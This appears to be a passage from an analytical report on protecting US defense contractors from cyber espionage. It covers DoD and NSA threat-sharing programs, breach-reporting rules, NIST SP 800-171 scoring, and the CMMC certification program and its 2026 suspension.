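| Cleared contractors | 2020 to 2022 | Russian state | No total published | Six months or more in some cases | Three US agencies |

Most of the known losses were unclassified files on ordinary company networks. This suggests that keeping classified data on separate networks works fairly well against remote hackers. The *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the F-35 intrusions supports this, since the hackers reportedly could not reach the most sensitive data. But the government is more likely to keep a classified loss secret, so the pattern in the public cases may partly reflect what officials were willing to disclose.

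Many of these cases involve suppliers, including the F-35 intrusions and the theft of EDO's presentation. C4ISRNET's *The Navy's plan to stop being woefully behind in cyber* (2019) reports that the Navy's chief information officer, Aaron Weis, said in October 2019 that second- and third-tier suppliers were the most exposed. These suppliers sell to other suppliers rather than directly to the main contractor, so DoD may have little contact with them. Large companies were also vulnerable, as the theft from Boeing showed.

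Hackers also tended to stay in contractors' networks for months or years, except at Lockheed, which was looking for unusual behavior by people who had logged in with valid passwords.

### The Navy's verdict in 2019

In October 2018, after several losses of classified and sensitive data, Navy Secretary Richard Spencer ordered an outside review of the Navy's cybersecurity. The reviewers conducted 85 interviews and visited 31 sites. The Navy released the review in March 2019 with a letter from Spencer (U.S. Navy, *Secretary of the Navy Releases Cybersecurity Readiness Review*, 2019).

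*Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor et al., 2019) concluded that foreign competitors had for years breached critical contractors' systems "with impunity." The Navy had relied on contractors to share information and report their own breaches, a system the review judged to have "demonstrably failed." The Navy knew of only a very small subset of incidents and fully investigated even fewer. The review also said that the industrial base "continues to hemorrhage critical data," as quoted by Federal News Network.

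The reviewers put much of the blame on the Navy. It had not foreseen that its rivals would attack its suppliers, did not treat contractors as partners and had not warned them adequately. What it knew was often so highly classified that officials could not easily share it. It had also failed to decide which information it absolutely had to protect. The reviewers also found a checklist mentality within the Navy, which valued compliance over results.

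Contract rules already required companies to protect sensitive data. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Navy Identifies Defense Industrial Base Cyber Shortcomings in New Report* (2019), the reviewers described "a flood of breaches" despite these rules and recommended holding individuals accountable for meeting the required standards.

The review is strong evidence that the Navy's managers did not know how much their contractors were losing. It is weaker evidence about the losses, because the reviewers did not investigate particular incidents and argued that nobody had a full count. They also wrote to persuade the Navy's leaders to change course, and made some sweeping claims, such as that the Navy was losing a global cyber war.

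Bayer and colleagues argued that contractors want to protect their own intellectual property and would defend themselves better if the Navy told them about threats early and often. This is probably true of a large company like Lockheed, which had the staff to act on what it learned. It is less certain for a small supplier, which may believe the warnings but be unable to afford staff to monitor its network.

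## Sharing threat intelligence with defense contractors

By 2019, DoD had been running a program to warn contractors about hackers for more than a decade, but Navy reviewers complained that year that contractors had received too little warning. The program relies on hackers reusing their tools. A team that emails a malicious attachment to one missile supplier will often send the same file to others, so the first company to notice it can protect the rest if the warning reaches them quickly enough.

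DoD's main center for sharing threat intelligence with defense contractors is the DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE), part of the DoD Cyber Crime Center. Much of what it shares is indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that a computer can search for automatically. An indicator might be the internet address to which hackers send stolen files, or the digital fingerprint of a malicious program. Hackers can easily change many of these, so indicators go out of date.

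### How a warning travels

When the exchange works as intended, it runs through these steps:

1. A contractor signs a standard Framework Agreement with DoD and names the employees who will handle the information. Either side can leave at any time.
2. The contractor discovers an intrusion and reports it through a DoD website. Most defense contracts require a report within 72 hours of discovery if the intrusion affects sensitive defense information, the system that holds it, or work that DoD considers operationally critical. This duty applies to companies outside the exchange too. Members can also report lesser incidents voluntarily.
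3. DCISE posts a copy of each mandatory report on a secret government network within two hours of receiving it, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. The center also notifies DoD's damage assessment office and the contracting officers for any contracts that may be affected.
4. Analysts study the report and any malicious software, and compare them with other companies' reports and government intelligence. The contractor must keep the affected storage media for 90 days in case DoD asks for them.
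5. DCISE removes the company's name, unless the company has waived anonymity, and sends indicators and advice to the other members, usually by encrypted email.

Under the current Department of Defense (2024) rule, members don't have to act on a warning, and if they do, they act at their own risk and expense. They may normally use the information only on systems in the United States and share it only with US citizens in their own company who need it. Members with at least a Secret facility clearance and secure communications equipment can also receive classified reports, which give more context.

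The rule also bars members from passing DoD's information to other companies without written permission. A large contractor that receives a warning therefore cannot simply forward it to a small supplier that hackers may target next. The supplier has to join the exchange itself, though it can authorize an outside security company to receive the information and report incidents on its behalf.

Anonymity makes companies more willing to report breaches, since a contractor that admits one may fear that competitors or DoD's buyers will hold it against the company. But anonymity also makes the reports less useful to anyone who needs to know which company was hacked.

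### From a small pilot to 80,000 eligible companies

DoD began the exchange as a pilot with a small group of contractors in 2007 and set up DCISE to run it in 2008. A 2012 rule turned the pilot into a permanent program for cleared contractors that could store classified material. In 2015 DoD opened it to cleared contractors generally, and in 2024 to any contractor whose own network handles the sensitive information covered by the reporting duty.

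The table compares the number of eligible companies with the number of members. The eligibility estimates come from the 2024 rule. The membership figures come from the same rule, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* (2014), and *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a 2026 presentation by DCISE's director, Terry Kalka.

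| Rule | Eligible companies | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2,650 in 2012 | 98 in December 2013 | 3.7% |
| 2015 | 12,000 in 2022 | About 1,000 in early 2024 | 8.3% |
| 2024 | 80,000 | More than 1,300 in 2026 | 1.6% |

The share of eligible companies that participate fell after 2024 because DoD made 68,000 more companies eligible and only about 300 joined. DoD had forecast 1,780 members after one year under the new rule, 2,580 after two and 8,000 after nine. About two years in, membership was roughly half the forecast.

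DoD had some reason to expect more companies to join. Applications rose from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, and 45 percent of the 2022 applicants were ineligible under the old rule. But only about 120 companies were in that group, which was weak evidence that thousands would join.

The 1.6 percent figure probably understates how much sensitive information the exchange helps protect, because its members include large contractors, which hold far more of it than a typical machine shop. The 80,000 figure is also a maximum, since DoD puts the reporting clause in some contracts without sharing any sensitive information. But most of the companies outside the exchange are likely to be small suppliers, which the Navy's chief information officer had called the most exposed.

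### The 2011 pilot with internet carriers

In May 2011, DoD began testing a way to protect contractors without giving them the classified information used to do it. The National Security Agency (NSA) turned its classified knowledge of malicious code into signatures, patterns that software can match, and gave them to internet carriers. The privacy group EPIC identified the carriers as AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink.

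The carriers checked contractors' incoming email against the signatures and quarantined anything that matched. They also redirected traffic bound for known malicious sites. Some Justice Department officials feared that the pilot would break laws against government surveillance of private internet traffic. NSA replied that the carriers would do the filtering and that the agency would not receive the malicious code they caught.

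About halfway through the planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said the pilot had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. The pilot also revealed hundreds of signatures that "we wouldn't previously have seen," according to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*.

DoD then commissioned an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, and the findings were much less favorable. Early signatures were "stale when deployed" and in many cases stopped only what the companies could have blocked themselves, according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. ExecutiveGov reported that only two of the 52 cases of malicious activity the pilot detected came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. DoD gave the study to Congress but did not release it publicly, and both accounts rely on a *Washington Post*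 article about it.

Lynn and the researchers may have counted different things, since one case can involve hundreds of emails. Lynn's figure could therefore be accurate without showing much about what NSA contributed, because NSA's signatures added nothing when a contractor's own filter would have caught the email anyway. NSA's data was needed in two cases, about 4 percent of the total. Those two could still have justified the effort if either would have become another three-year breach like the one at QinetiQ, but the published accounts do not describe them.

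The evaluation also found that carriers could be trusted with NSA's data, that the government did not need to monitor private networks directly, and that companies with weaker defenses could benefit most. But DoD had tested the idea mainly on companies that needed it least, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, which had some of the strongest defenses in the industry.

The head of Cyber Command later conceded that DoD had early problems with how it shared the data. He said officials had since applied the lessons, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

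Some participants left before the improvements. Five of the 17 companies withdrew during the pilot and one carrier left at the end, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012). The companies had to pay the carriers for the filtering, and a DoD spokesman said those that left had put their resources into other priorities. Four of the five were considering a version in which the government would send them the signatures directly, which suggests they still wanted NSA's information but did not think the carriers' service was worth its price.

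The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over the carrier program in 2012 and later offered it to other industries as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. In July 2014 the DHS Office of Inspector General found that the department still relied on manual review, which had made the quality of the indicators inconsistent.

### DCISE's figures and a $1.3 billion claim

In fiscal year 2025, DCISE sent 1,260 reports and other threat products containing 131,000 indicators, according to Kalka. It also ran a service that analyzed logs from more than 350 contractors' firewalls and automatically blocked the most suspicious traffic, about 46,000 times a month. That works out to roughly four blocks per firewall per day.

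These numbers measure DCISE's activity, but not how many thefts it prevented. Blocking an automated scan that would have failed anyway counts the same as blocking the first step of a serious intrusion. Kalka also said that 95 percent of DCISE's threat data is not commercially available. This is a better argument for the exchange, because members could not buy the same information elsewhere, but exclusive data may never match an attack.

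The exchange also depends on how much its members report. Contractors sent 4,371 voluntary reports from 2015 through 2021, or about 620 a year. In its cost estimate for the 2024 rule, DoD assumed that each member would send five a year, which would be about 6,500 a year at the current membership. Each report takes about two hours to prepare, and most of the benefit goes to other companies, so a busy security team has little reason to write one.

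In a related program, volunteer researchers look for flaws in contractors' publicly accessible systems and report them so that the owners can fix them. Kalka claimed in the presentation that this program saved about $1.3 billion in incident response. Companies can take part without belonging to the exchange, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DIB Support and Resources*.

In 2025, researchers reported 231 flaws, and companies fixed 128 of them. The center apparently multiplied 128 by $10.22 million, an IBM estimate of the average cost of a data breach, to get $1.308 billion.

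This calculation assumes that every flaw would otherwise have caused a separate breach of average cost. But hackers leave many flaws unexploited, and several flaws may be on the same system. If one in 20 would have caused a breach, the saving would be about $65 million. Nobody has published evidence for either assumption. The calculation also uses the cost of a typical commercial breach and leaves out the military value of stolen designs, although DoD runs the program mainly to protect those designs. The 128 repaired flaws are an achievement, and the center would have made a stronger case by reporting only that number.

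### What Transportation Command did not know

In April 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating how much US Transportation Command knew about hacks of its contractors. The command moves troops and equipment, and private airlines provide more than 90 percent of its passenger capacity. Hackers who got into an airline's network could therefore learn about a deployment or disrupt it.

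The Senate Armed Services Committee found at least 20 successful intrusions by sophisticated hackers in about a year. It said investigators had attributed all of them to China. Transportation Command knew of two. The committee learned of 11 by questioning a sample of contractors, and the FBI or DoD agencies already knew of at least nine others.

DoD already had some of the missing information through its own exchange. Six Transportation Command contractors in the exchange had reported ten successful intrusions to the Cyber Crime Center, but the command had heard about only one.

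Anonymity was part of the reason. A government office that wanted a victim's name had to submit a written request explaining why. Transportation Command told the committee that, without the name, it could not tell whether an intrusion concerned one of its contractors, so it could not justify asking. The agreement allowed the center to disclose names when national security was at stake, but the command had never given the center a list of the companies it depended on. The command finally sent a list of 80 contractors to the FBI and Air Force investigators in January 2014, but did not identify which were critical.

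The contractors were also slow to report. One member reported intrusions to the center four to nearly seven months after discovering them, although its agreement called for a report within 72 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable. Transportation Command had put its own reporting clause in contracts with more than 80 companies since 2010, but by August 2013 it had received only two reports. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee had understood it as the command intended.

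The clause could also miss intrusions at airlines that do little military work until a crisis, because it covered only networks that held DoD data at the time of the intrusion. The Senate Armed Services Committee therefore proposed a law that would identify operationally critical contractors, require them to report successful intrusions by hackers suspected of working for a government, and choose one DoD office to receive the reports, according to its *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*. In 2015, DoD issued broader reporting rules in response to new laws. The Cyber Crime Center may now give a company's name to organizations whose missions an intrusion could affect.

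### Late reports and SolarWinds

The 2015 rules produced more reports, but many were late or incomplete. Contractors filed more than 1,500 mandatory reports from September 2015 through 2021, according to GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022). If as many as 80,000 companies had to report, they filed about one report for every 50 companies in more than six years. Some companies may have had nothing to report, but others probably missed intrusions or chose not to report them.

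From a sample of the reports, GAO estimated that 51 percent arrived more than four days after the company discovered the incident. GAO allowed an extra day because its data did not include exact hours. About 20 percent took more than 20 days. In 55 percent of reports, the company did not know whether the hackers had succeeded, and only 11 percent had a follow-up report.

Contractors told GAO that three days was reasonable for a first report, but that they would know little by then. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center said that getting complete information was generally more important than getting it quickly. That makes sense for assessing what DoD has lost, but other companies may benefit more from a warning about a single malicious address on the first day than from a full account three weeks later.

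The clearest failure came during the Russian SolarWinds campaign, which spread malicious code through a corrupted software update. Center officials told GAO that several contractors found the code on their networks but did not report it because they had not seen it run or seen any data leave.

DoD's definition of a cyber incident includes actions with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, which seems to cover a Russian back door that nobody has used yet. But the officials acknowledged that the contract language might not be clear enough. Some companies also started counting the 72 hours only after an internal review confirmed the incident, which could delay a report by several weeks.

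The companies that didn't report the malicious code in SolarWinds software may have lost nothing. But thousands of organizations used the same software, and an early report could have prompted the others to look for the code. A rule that only requires companies to report confirmed losses will miss many of the sightings that are most useful as warnings.

The center also could not enforce the deadline. Enforcing it was the job of each contract's contracting officer, whose main concern is usually getting the work delivered. GAO found that teams monitoring contractors' connections to DoD's network recorded incidents in a separate system, and that center officials did not know these reports existed.

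DoD has since arranged for the center and Cyber Command to exchange information regularly. In May 2023, it also began briefing contractors on reporting, and it offered them free security services. GAO accepted these steps and closed its recommendation on late and incomplete reports, but it has not published new figures showing whether the reports have improved.

### The NSA tip of December 2012

An NSA warning helped prevent one large theft from a defense contractor. On December 14, 2012, NSA's Threat Operations Center told the FBI that hackers had planted malicious software on the company's network. The FBI and the company acted the same day and kept 150 gigabytes of data from being stolen, according to emptywheel's *NSA's Section 702 Success* (2013). That is about twice as much data as Su Bin's team said it took on the C-17.

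The blog's account is based on a leaked NSA slide that *Le Monde* had published. The slide promoted a surveillance program, so NSA had reason to choose an impressive example. The blog's account also omits the company's name and what the hackers had already taken. But NSA did not write the slide for the public, and the claim includes a specific date and quantity, which make it more credible than Lynn's "hundreds" of stopped intrusions.

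NSA found the intrusion by collecting internet traffic under a law that permits surveillance of foreigners abroad, so it did not have to wait for the contractor to notice the hackers and report them to DCISE. The FBI also knew which company to call, whereas an anonymous bulletin would have left every recipient to search its own network. The government also caught Thomas Cavanagh, the engineer who tried to sell stealth secrets, by watching foreign targets.

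This approach is hard to extend to tens of thousands of companies. NSA can warn a contractor only if it happens to be watching the right hackers, and a warning may reveal to the hackers that they are being watched. A warning also helps only if someone at the company can respond that day.

### NSA's free services for contractors

Small contractors often cannot use a list of threat indicators because they have no staff to load it into their defenses. NSA now offers them protection that requires less work. Any company with an active DoD contract or access to nonpublic DoD information can apply for it, according to NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024).

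The best-known service filters the domain name system, which computers use to find a website's numerical address before connecting to it. The service blocks lookups of sites known to be malicious, so an employee who clicks a link to one cannot connect. It can also stop malicious software already on a computer from contacting the hackers who control it, if the software looks up a domain name known to be malicious.

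NSA was testing a secure DNS service with a group of contractors in 2020. Anne Neuberger, then its director of cybersecurity, said an NSA analysis had found that DNS filtering could hinder 92 percent of malware attacks, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Pilot Providing Secure DNS Services to DIB*. Her figure was an estimate and did not measure the service's results for those contractors.

By November 2024, the service had blocked 4 billion suspicious lookups. One infected computer can try the same address thousands of times, so the number of attacks was lower. Indicators from NSA accounted for more than 140 million of the blocks, or about 3.5 percent, and commercial data presumably accounted for most of the rest. In the 2011 pilot, NSA's data alone had accounted for about 4 percent of detections. The two figures count different things, but both suggest that secret intelligence adds a small amount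 to what good commercial defenses already catch. The additional detections could still include attacks by the most skilled foreign hackers, who take care to avoid tools that commercial companies recognize.

For a company with weak defenses, the main benefit may be ordinary protection at no charge. By late 2024, NSA had found more than 30,000 serious vulnerabilities in contractors' systems. A later testing service, which NSA developed with the founder of the security company Horizon3.ai, identified 50,000 vulnerabilities at 200 contractors, an average of 250 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. Fixing a vulnerability protects a company against any hacker who might use it, including those NSA doesn't know about.

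About 1,000 contractors were using NSA's services by then, according to Infosecurity Magazine. DCISE has about as many members, and both numbers are small compared with the 80,000 companies that may have to report intrusions. The magazine lists AI companies whose models DoD is adopting among the small contractors that need such help.

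## Cybersecurity standards and audits for contractors

Contractors can ignore DCISE's warnings and turn down NSA's free services, but those that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) for DoD must meet minimum security standards on their own networks. DoD gave them until the end of 2017 to meet the standards. It has mostly let companies judge their own compliance, and in July 2026 it suspended a plan to make many of them pass an outside audit.

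### From contract clause to score

Most DoD contracts include DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause from DoD's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause contains the 72-hour reporting rule and requires contractors that hold CUI to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. DoD uses revision 2, which has 110 requirements. They include technical measures, such as making users prove their identity with something besides a password, and management practices, such as training staff and keeping a record of who enters the building.

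The company writes a security plan that describes how it meets each requirement, calculates a score and posts the score in a DoD database. DoD began asking for these scores in late 2020. At first there was no minimum, so a company could post a poor score and still win a contract if it had a plan to improve. *Does the Defense Department's New Approach to Industrial Base Cybersecurity*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, pointed out that hackers look for the weakest supplier, and a company's network stays vulnerable until the planned fixes are made.

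A contractor must put the same clause into any subcontract that involves the protected information, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. The duty can therefore pass through several companies that have no direct contract with DoD. A main contractor that is unsure what a supplier will eventually need to see has good reason to demand full compliance from the start, which protects the main contractor at the supplier's expense. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that main contractors increasingly demand this of small suppliers that don't currently need CUI for their work.

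### Why a score of 88 can still fail

Every company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap endangers the network. Suppose a small manufacturer has 12 gaps:

| Example of a gap | Number of gaps | Points lost for each | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees log in with only a password | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Employees have more access than their jobs require | 3 | 3 | 9 |
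| Idle computers do not lock their screens | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| All gaps | 12 | | 22 |

The manufacturer scores 110 − 22 = 88. That is 80 percent of the maximum and the lowest score eligible for a conditional pass under CMMC, DoD's program for checking compliance. A company with a conditional pass has 180 days to close its remaining gaps.

This manufacturer would still fail, because the program also limits which gaps may stay open. Only one-point gaps qualify, with one exception. A company that encrypts CUI with software the government has not validated loses three points, but may leave that gap open. A few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, must also be met before a company can pass. The manufacturer must therefore first fix its password problem and its three-point gaps, except for the encryption gap if that is one of them.

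A company with a single five-point gap scores 105 and fails, while one with 22 permitted one-point gaps scores 88 and conditionally passes. The score roughly measures how much work is left, but a contracting officer who compares companies by score alone could easily pick the one with the more dangerous gap.

Scores can be negative. The point values add up to 313, so a company that has written a security plan but done nothing else scores −203.

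### How self-reporting worked out

In 2019, DoD's inspector general examined contractors' networks and found problems including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and known but unfixed vulnerabilities. In 2022, the inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors and found that all of them violated the NIST standards, according to CSIS. That result would be surprising if most contractors were complying, although 10 companies are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole industry, and a violation can be minor.

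The main legal threat to a contractor that exaggerates its compliance is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly bills it under false pretenses. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, published by Hive Systems, which sells compliance services, cites two recent settlements and notes that a false certification can create liability even if no breach occurs.

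MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defense contractor, paid $4.6 million in 2025. According to the Justice Department, it had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told MORSE that its real score was −142. MORSE did not correct the figure in DoD's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 the same year. The government alleged that a university laboratory doing cybersecurity research for DoD had not run antivirus software on its computers, and that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide network that did not exist. The case ended without a finding of liability.

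These cases show that a reported score can be wrong by more than 200 points, but not how often that happens. Whistleblowers started both cases, so similar exaggerations at companies where nobody complained would have gone unnoticed. A company that accurately reported a score of 40 might also have worried about losing work to a competitor that falsely claimed 104.

### What CMMC was supposed to change

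In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told DoD to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its contractors, and DoD created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) that year. Its main purpose was to check whether companies met requirements that already applied to them. The first version also added some security practices of its own, set five levels, and required an outside assessment of every company.

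Contractors complained that CMMC was complex and expensive, especially the assessments. In November 2021 DoD announced a simpler version that cut the levels to three and let more companies assess themselves. It also dropped the practices that existed only in CMMC, according to the trade publication PubKGroup. DoD issued the final rule for the program in October 2024.

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
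|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a federal contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An accredited private firm every three years, or the company itself if the CUI is not defense-related |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | DoD's own assessment center, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. A false affirmation can lead to a False Claims Act case.

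Outside assessors at Level 2 read the contractor's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. They work for private firms that the contractor hires and pays, unlike the government inspectors who visit companies with classified work. This saves DoD from hiring thousands of inspectors, but it gives the firms a commercial reason to be lenient. DoD tries to counter this by assessing the firms' own networks and by having The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body, authorize and oversee the firms.

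DoD began phasing in the program on November 10, 2025. For the first year, companies could usually satisfy it with self-assessments. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have required companies to pass an outside assessment to win many contracts that involve CUI. Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027, and the program was to cover all relevant contracts in November 2028.

### Ninety-two firms for 80,000 companies

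GAO warned in March 2026 that there might not be enough assessors for Phase II. As of December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms. Another 14 had passed DoD's assessment and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. The firms had 633 certified assessors available, including 290 qualified to lead a team.

The program had a large shortage of assessors. If nearly all of the 80,000 companies in DoD's 2024 estimate needed an outside assessment every three years, assessors would have to complete roughly 26,700 a year. That is about 92 for each lead assessor, or nearly two a week. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the program needed thousands of assessors.

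DoD officials told GAO that they had not evaluated the risk of a shortage of assessors because the supply was outside their control. If there were too few, senior officials could waive the assessments. GAO replied that DoD should plan for risks it can't control, and that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of a program meant to verify compliance. DoD agreed to produce a plan.

GAO also found that CMMC still used revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, although NIST had published revision 3 in May 2024. Officials at The Cyber AB and its training organization said it could take them up to a year to update the training and exams after a change. GAO did not report how many companies had earned a certificate, so its review shows more about the shortage of assessors than about contractors' progress.

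### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, DoD suspended Phase II, four months before it was due to start. Contracting officers had to remove both the outside assessments and DoD's own Level 3 assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). A new task force had 60 days to review the program.

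DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote in a memo that the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was "structurally incompatible" with DoD's need to expand the defense industrial base rapidly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). She told reporters that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments but only about 100 assessors were approved to do them. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* quotes her as saying "the math just simply doesn't math." She also said that later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year.

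Davies's comparison made the shortage sound worse than it was. The "100 assessors" were firms that could each employ many people, and her figure of 100,000 companies was well above DoD's 2024 estimate of how many hold CUI. But even the lower figures imply a severe shortage, so she was right that most companies could not have been certified by November.

A shortage of assessors alone does not justify suspending all the required assessments, because DoD could have started with the companies that hold the most sensitive CUI and added others as the number of assessors grew. The suspension makes more sense as part of a wider push to buy weapons faster and attract new suppliers, which DoD also gave as a reason.

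Contractors must still meet all 110 security requirements, report incidents and post their scores, and DoD still carries out some assessments itself. Ramish and Prince, lawyers who advise contractors, argue that the pause may even increase companies' legal risk, because the government will rely more heavily on what companies say about themselves.

### How much of the cost comes from the audit

The Small Business Administration (SBA) had pressed DoD for the change. SBA (2026) estimated that a small company's total compliance costs could reach about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment, or $388,600 with a self-assessment.

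These figures imply that most of the cost would remain even without an outside audit. A company at the top of SBA's range would spend about two-thirds as much if it assessed itself. Much of that money goes to the security measures themselves, such as encryption, new login tools and staff to monitor the network. Companies with CUI should have had these in place years ago.

DoD's estimates, which leave out the cost of the security measures, were much lower. It expected a small company to spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2, according to CSIS. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessment firm, and the rest would cover the company's preparation, paperwork and time. SBA's two figures differ by about $205,000, twice DoD's estimate for the whole assessment, but this difference is not a reliable measure of what an audit costs because the two figures may describe different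 kinds of companies.

SBA's top figure also seems to be for an expensive case. DoD's $7 billion a year, spread over 100,000 companies, comes to about $70,000 each, or $210,000 over the three years a certificate lasts.

Even $70,000 a year can be too much for a machine shop that makes a few parts for DoD, and the shop has to spend much of the money before it knows whether it will win a contract. A contractor whose costs DoD reimburses may be able to bill for some of the security work, but one with a fixed-price contract has to include the cost in future bids. Established suppliers with compliant networks therefore have an advantage over newcomers. CSIS suggests the government could help with loans that companies repay over time through their contracts. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that companies can use for CMMC costs.

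### What companies told DoD

DoD asked contractors which requirements reduced risk the most and which created the most work for the least benefit. It also asked whether their self-assessments had improved security or were done "only for compliance purposes," according to the SBA Office of Advocacy.

DoD received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to Davies, more than half supported the pause and some level of reform. This is weak evidence that the pause was wise, since the companies that respond to such a request are likely to be those most bothered by the rules. Some respondents also spoke for many companies. One of them, a contractors' association called the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, supported the pause and argued in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing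 Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) that the shortage of assessors was driving up costs.

Respondents' complaints are more informative than the number who supported the pause. Federal News Network obtained internal DoD summaries of 997 responses, including 509 from the defense industry. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, respondents often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments. Apart from the assessments and part of the documentation, these burdens come mainly from the security requirements, which DoD did not suspend.

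Uncertainty about CUI is mostly the government's fault. If a program office marks documents inconsistently, a careful supplier may treat everything as CUI and bring its whole network under the 110 requirements. Better marking would let the supplier keep CUI on a few computers and protect those properly. This would probably save some companies more money than canceling the audit, and it would not weaken security.

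In October the task force listed several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems describes the main ideas:

- mark CUI more consistently and explain which systems need protection;
- give assessors clearer guidance so that they interpret the requirements in the same way;
- give companies credit for work they have already done under other security standards;
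- change the deadlines for closing some gaps;
- move to revision 3 of SP 800-171;
- possibly restart Phase II for a narrower group of companies.

As of October 30, DoD had not approved any of these options or set a new date for outside assessments. In July, its officials had declined to rule out canceling the program.

Some companies are still seeking certification despite the suspension. In a later survey by Redspin, which performs the assessments, most respondents had either earned a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin benefits if companies keep seeking certificates, and its respondents may be more committed to certification than most companies. But a company may want a certificate even if DoD doesn't require it, since it can help win work from main contractors. The Cyber AB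 also promotes a certificate as the "best insurance policy" against a False Claims Act case.

### Security or paperwork

Katie Arrington, who helped create CMMC and later served as DoD's acting chief information officer, is the program's best-known defender. In June 2025 she told contractors who called CMMC too hard, "What you're saying is you're noncompliant," according to MeriTalk's *DoD's Arrington*. A month after the suspension, Arrington (2026) argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that self-reporting had been failing and that DoD should improve the program without loosening its standard.

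Arrington has a personal stake in the program, but her main point is hard to rebut. Companies had promised to meet these requirements, and many had been paid for work under contracts that included them. A company that now finds it cannot afford to comply fully may have underbid a competitor that had already paid for proper security. The inspector general's findings and the MORSE case also support her view that DoD cannot take companies at their word.

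Davies replied that "compliance doesn't equal security." A certificate lasts three years, but a network can change within a week of the assessment, and so can the methods hackers use. She mentioned AI in particular, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. She also objected that CMMC deals only with protecting data and doesn't help manufacturers keep a production line running during an attack.

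Critics also say that CMMC makes companies spend more on proving their security than on improving it. DefenseScoop found that the hardest part of complying is often documenting what a company does and who is responsible for it, rather than adding new protection. Some of that work is useful, because a company that has never listed its computers can't tell whether one is missing a software update. But a small company with one computer specialist may have to choose between writing a policy about updates and installing them.

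Both sides have a point, but the pause does little to address Davies's own objection. It replaces independent assessments with self-assessments, which are just as much snapshots, and Level 2 companies have to do a full one only every three years. If DoD wants continuous evidence, it could scan contractors' systems regularly or require them to share security logs. DCISE and NSA already offer voluntary versions of both.

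Neither Arrington nor her critics have shown how much compliance reduces theft, or whether certification keeps secrets from China. DoD could study this by comparing breaches at companies with high verified scores and at similar companies with low ones, but it would have to account for better-protected companies noticing more of their breaches.

### What the top level adds

NIST based the requirements in SP 800-171 on the protections that federal agencies use when a leak would do moderate harm, and did not design them mainly to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. For CUI tied to critical programs or especially valuable systems, it wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, with 35 enhanced requirements. GAO describes these as a response to the "advanced persistent threat," a term for skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for a state, who keep trying until they get in.

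The basic 110 requirements can still hinder some state hackers. The Russian groups that attacked cleared contractors from 2020 to 2022 guessed passwords and exploited known software flaws. Requiring a second login step and installing updates promptly make these attacks harder. But the 2011 attack on Lockheed used data stolen from RSA to get past this kind of second step, and Boeing's firewalls and detection systems only slowed Su Bin's team.

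Level 3 of CMMC uses 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements. A company must monitor its network around the clock and have a team that can respond to an incident within 24 hours. It must also search for intruders who have escaped detection and, at least once a year, have employees or outside testers attack its defenses to test them. These measures resemble what Lockheed already had in 2011, and they should help other companies find intruders sooner.

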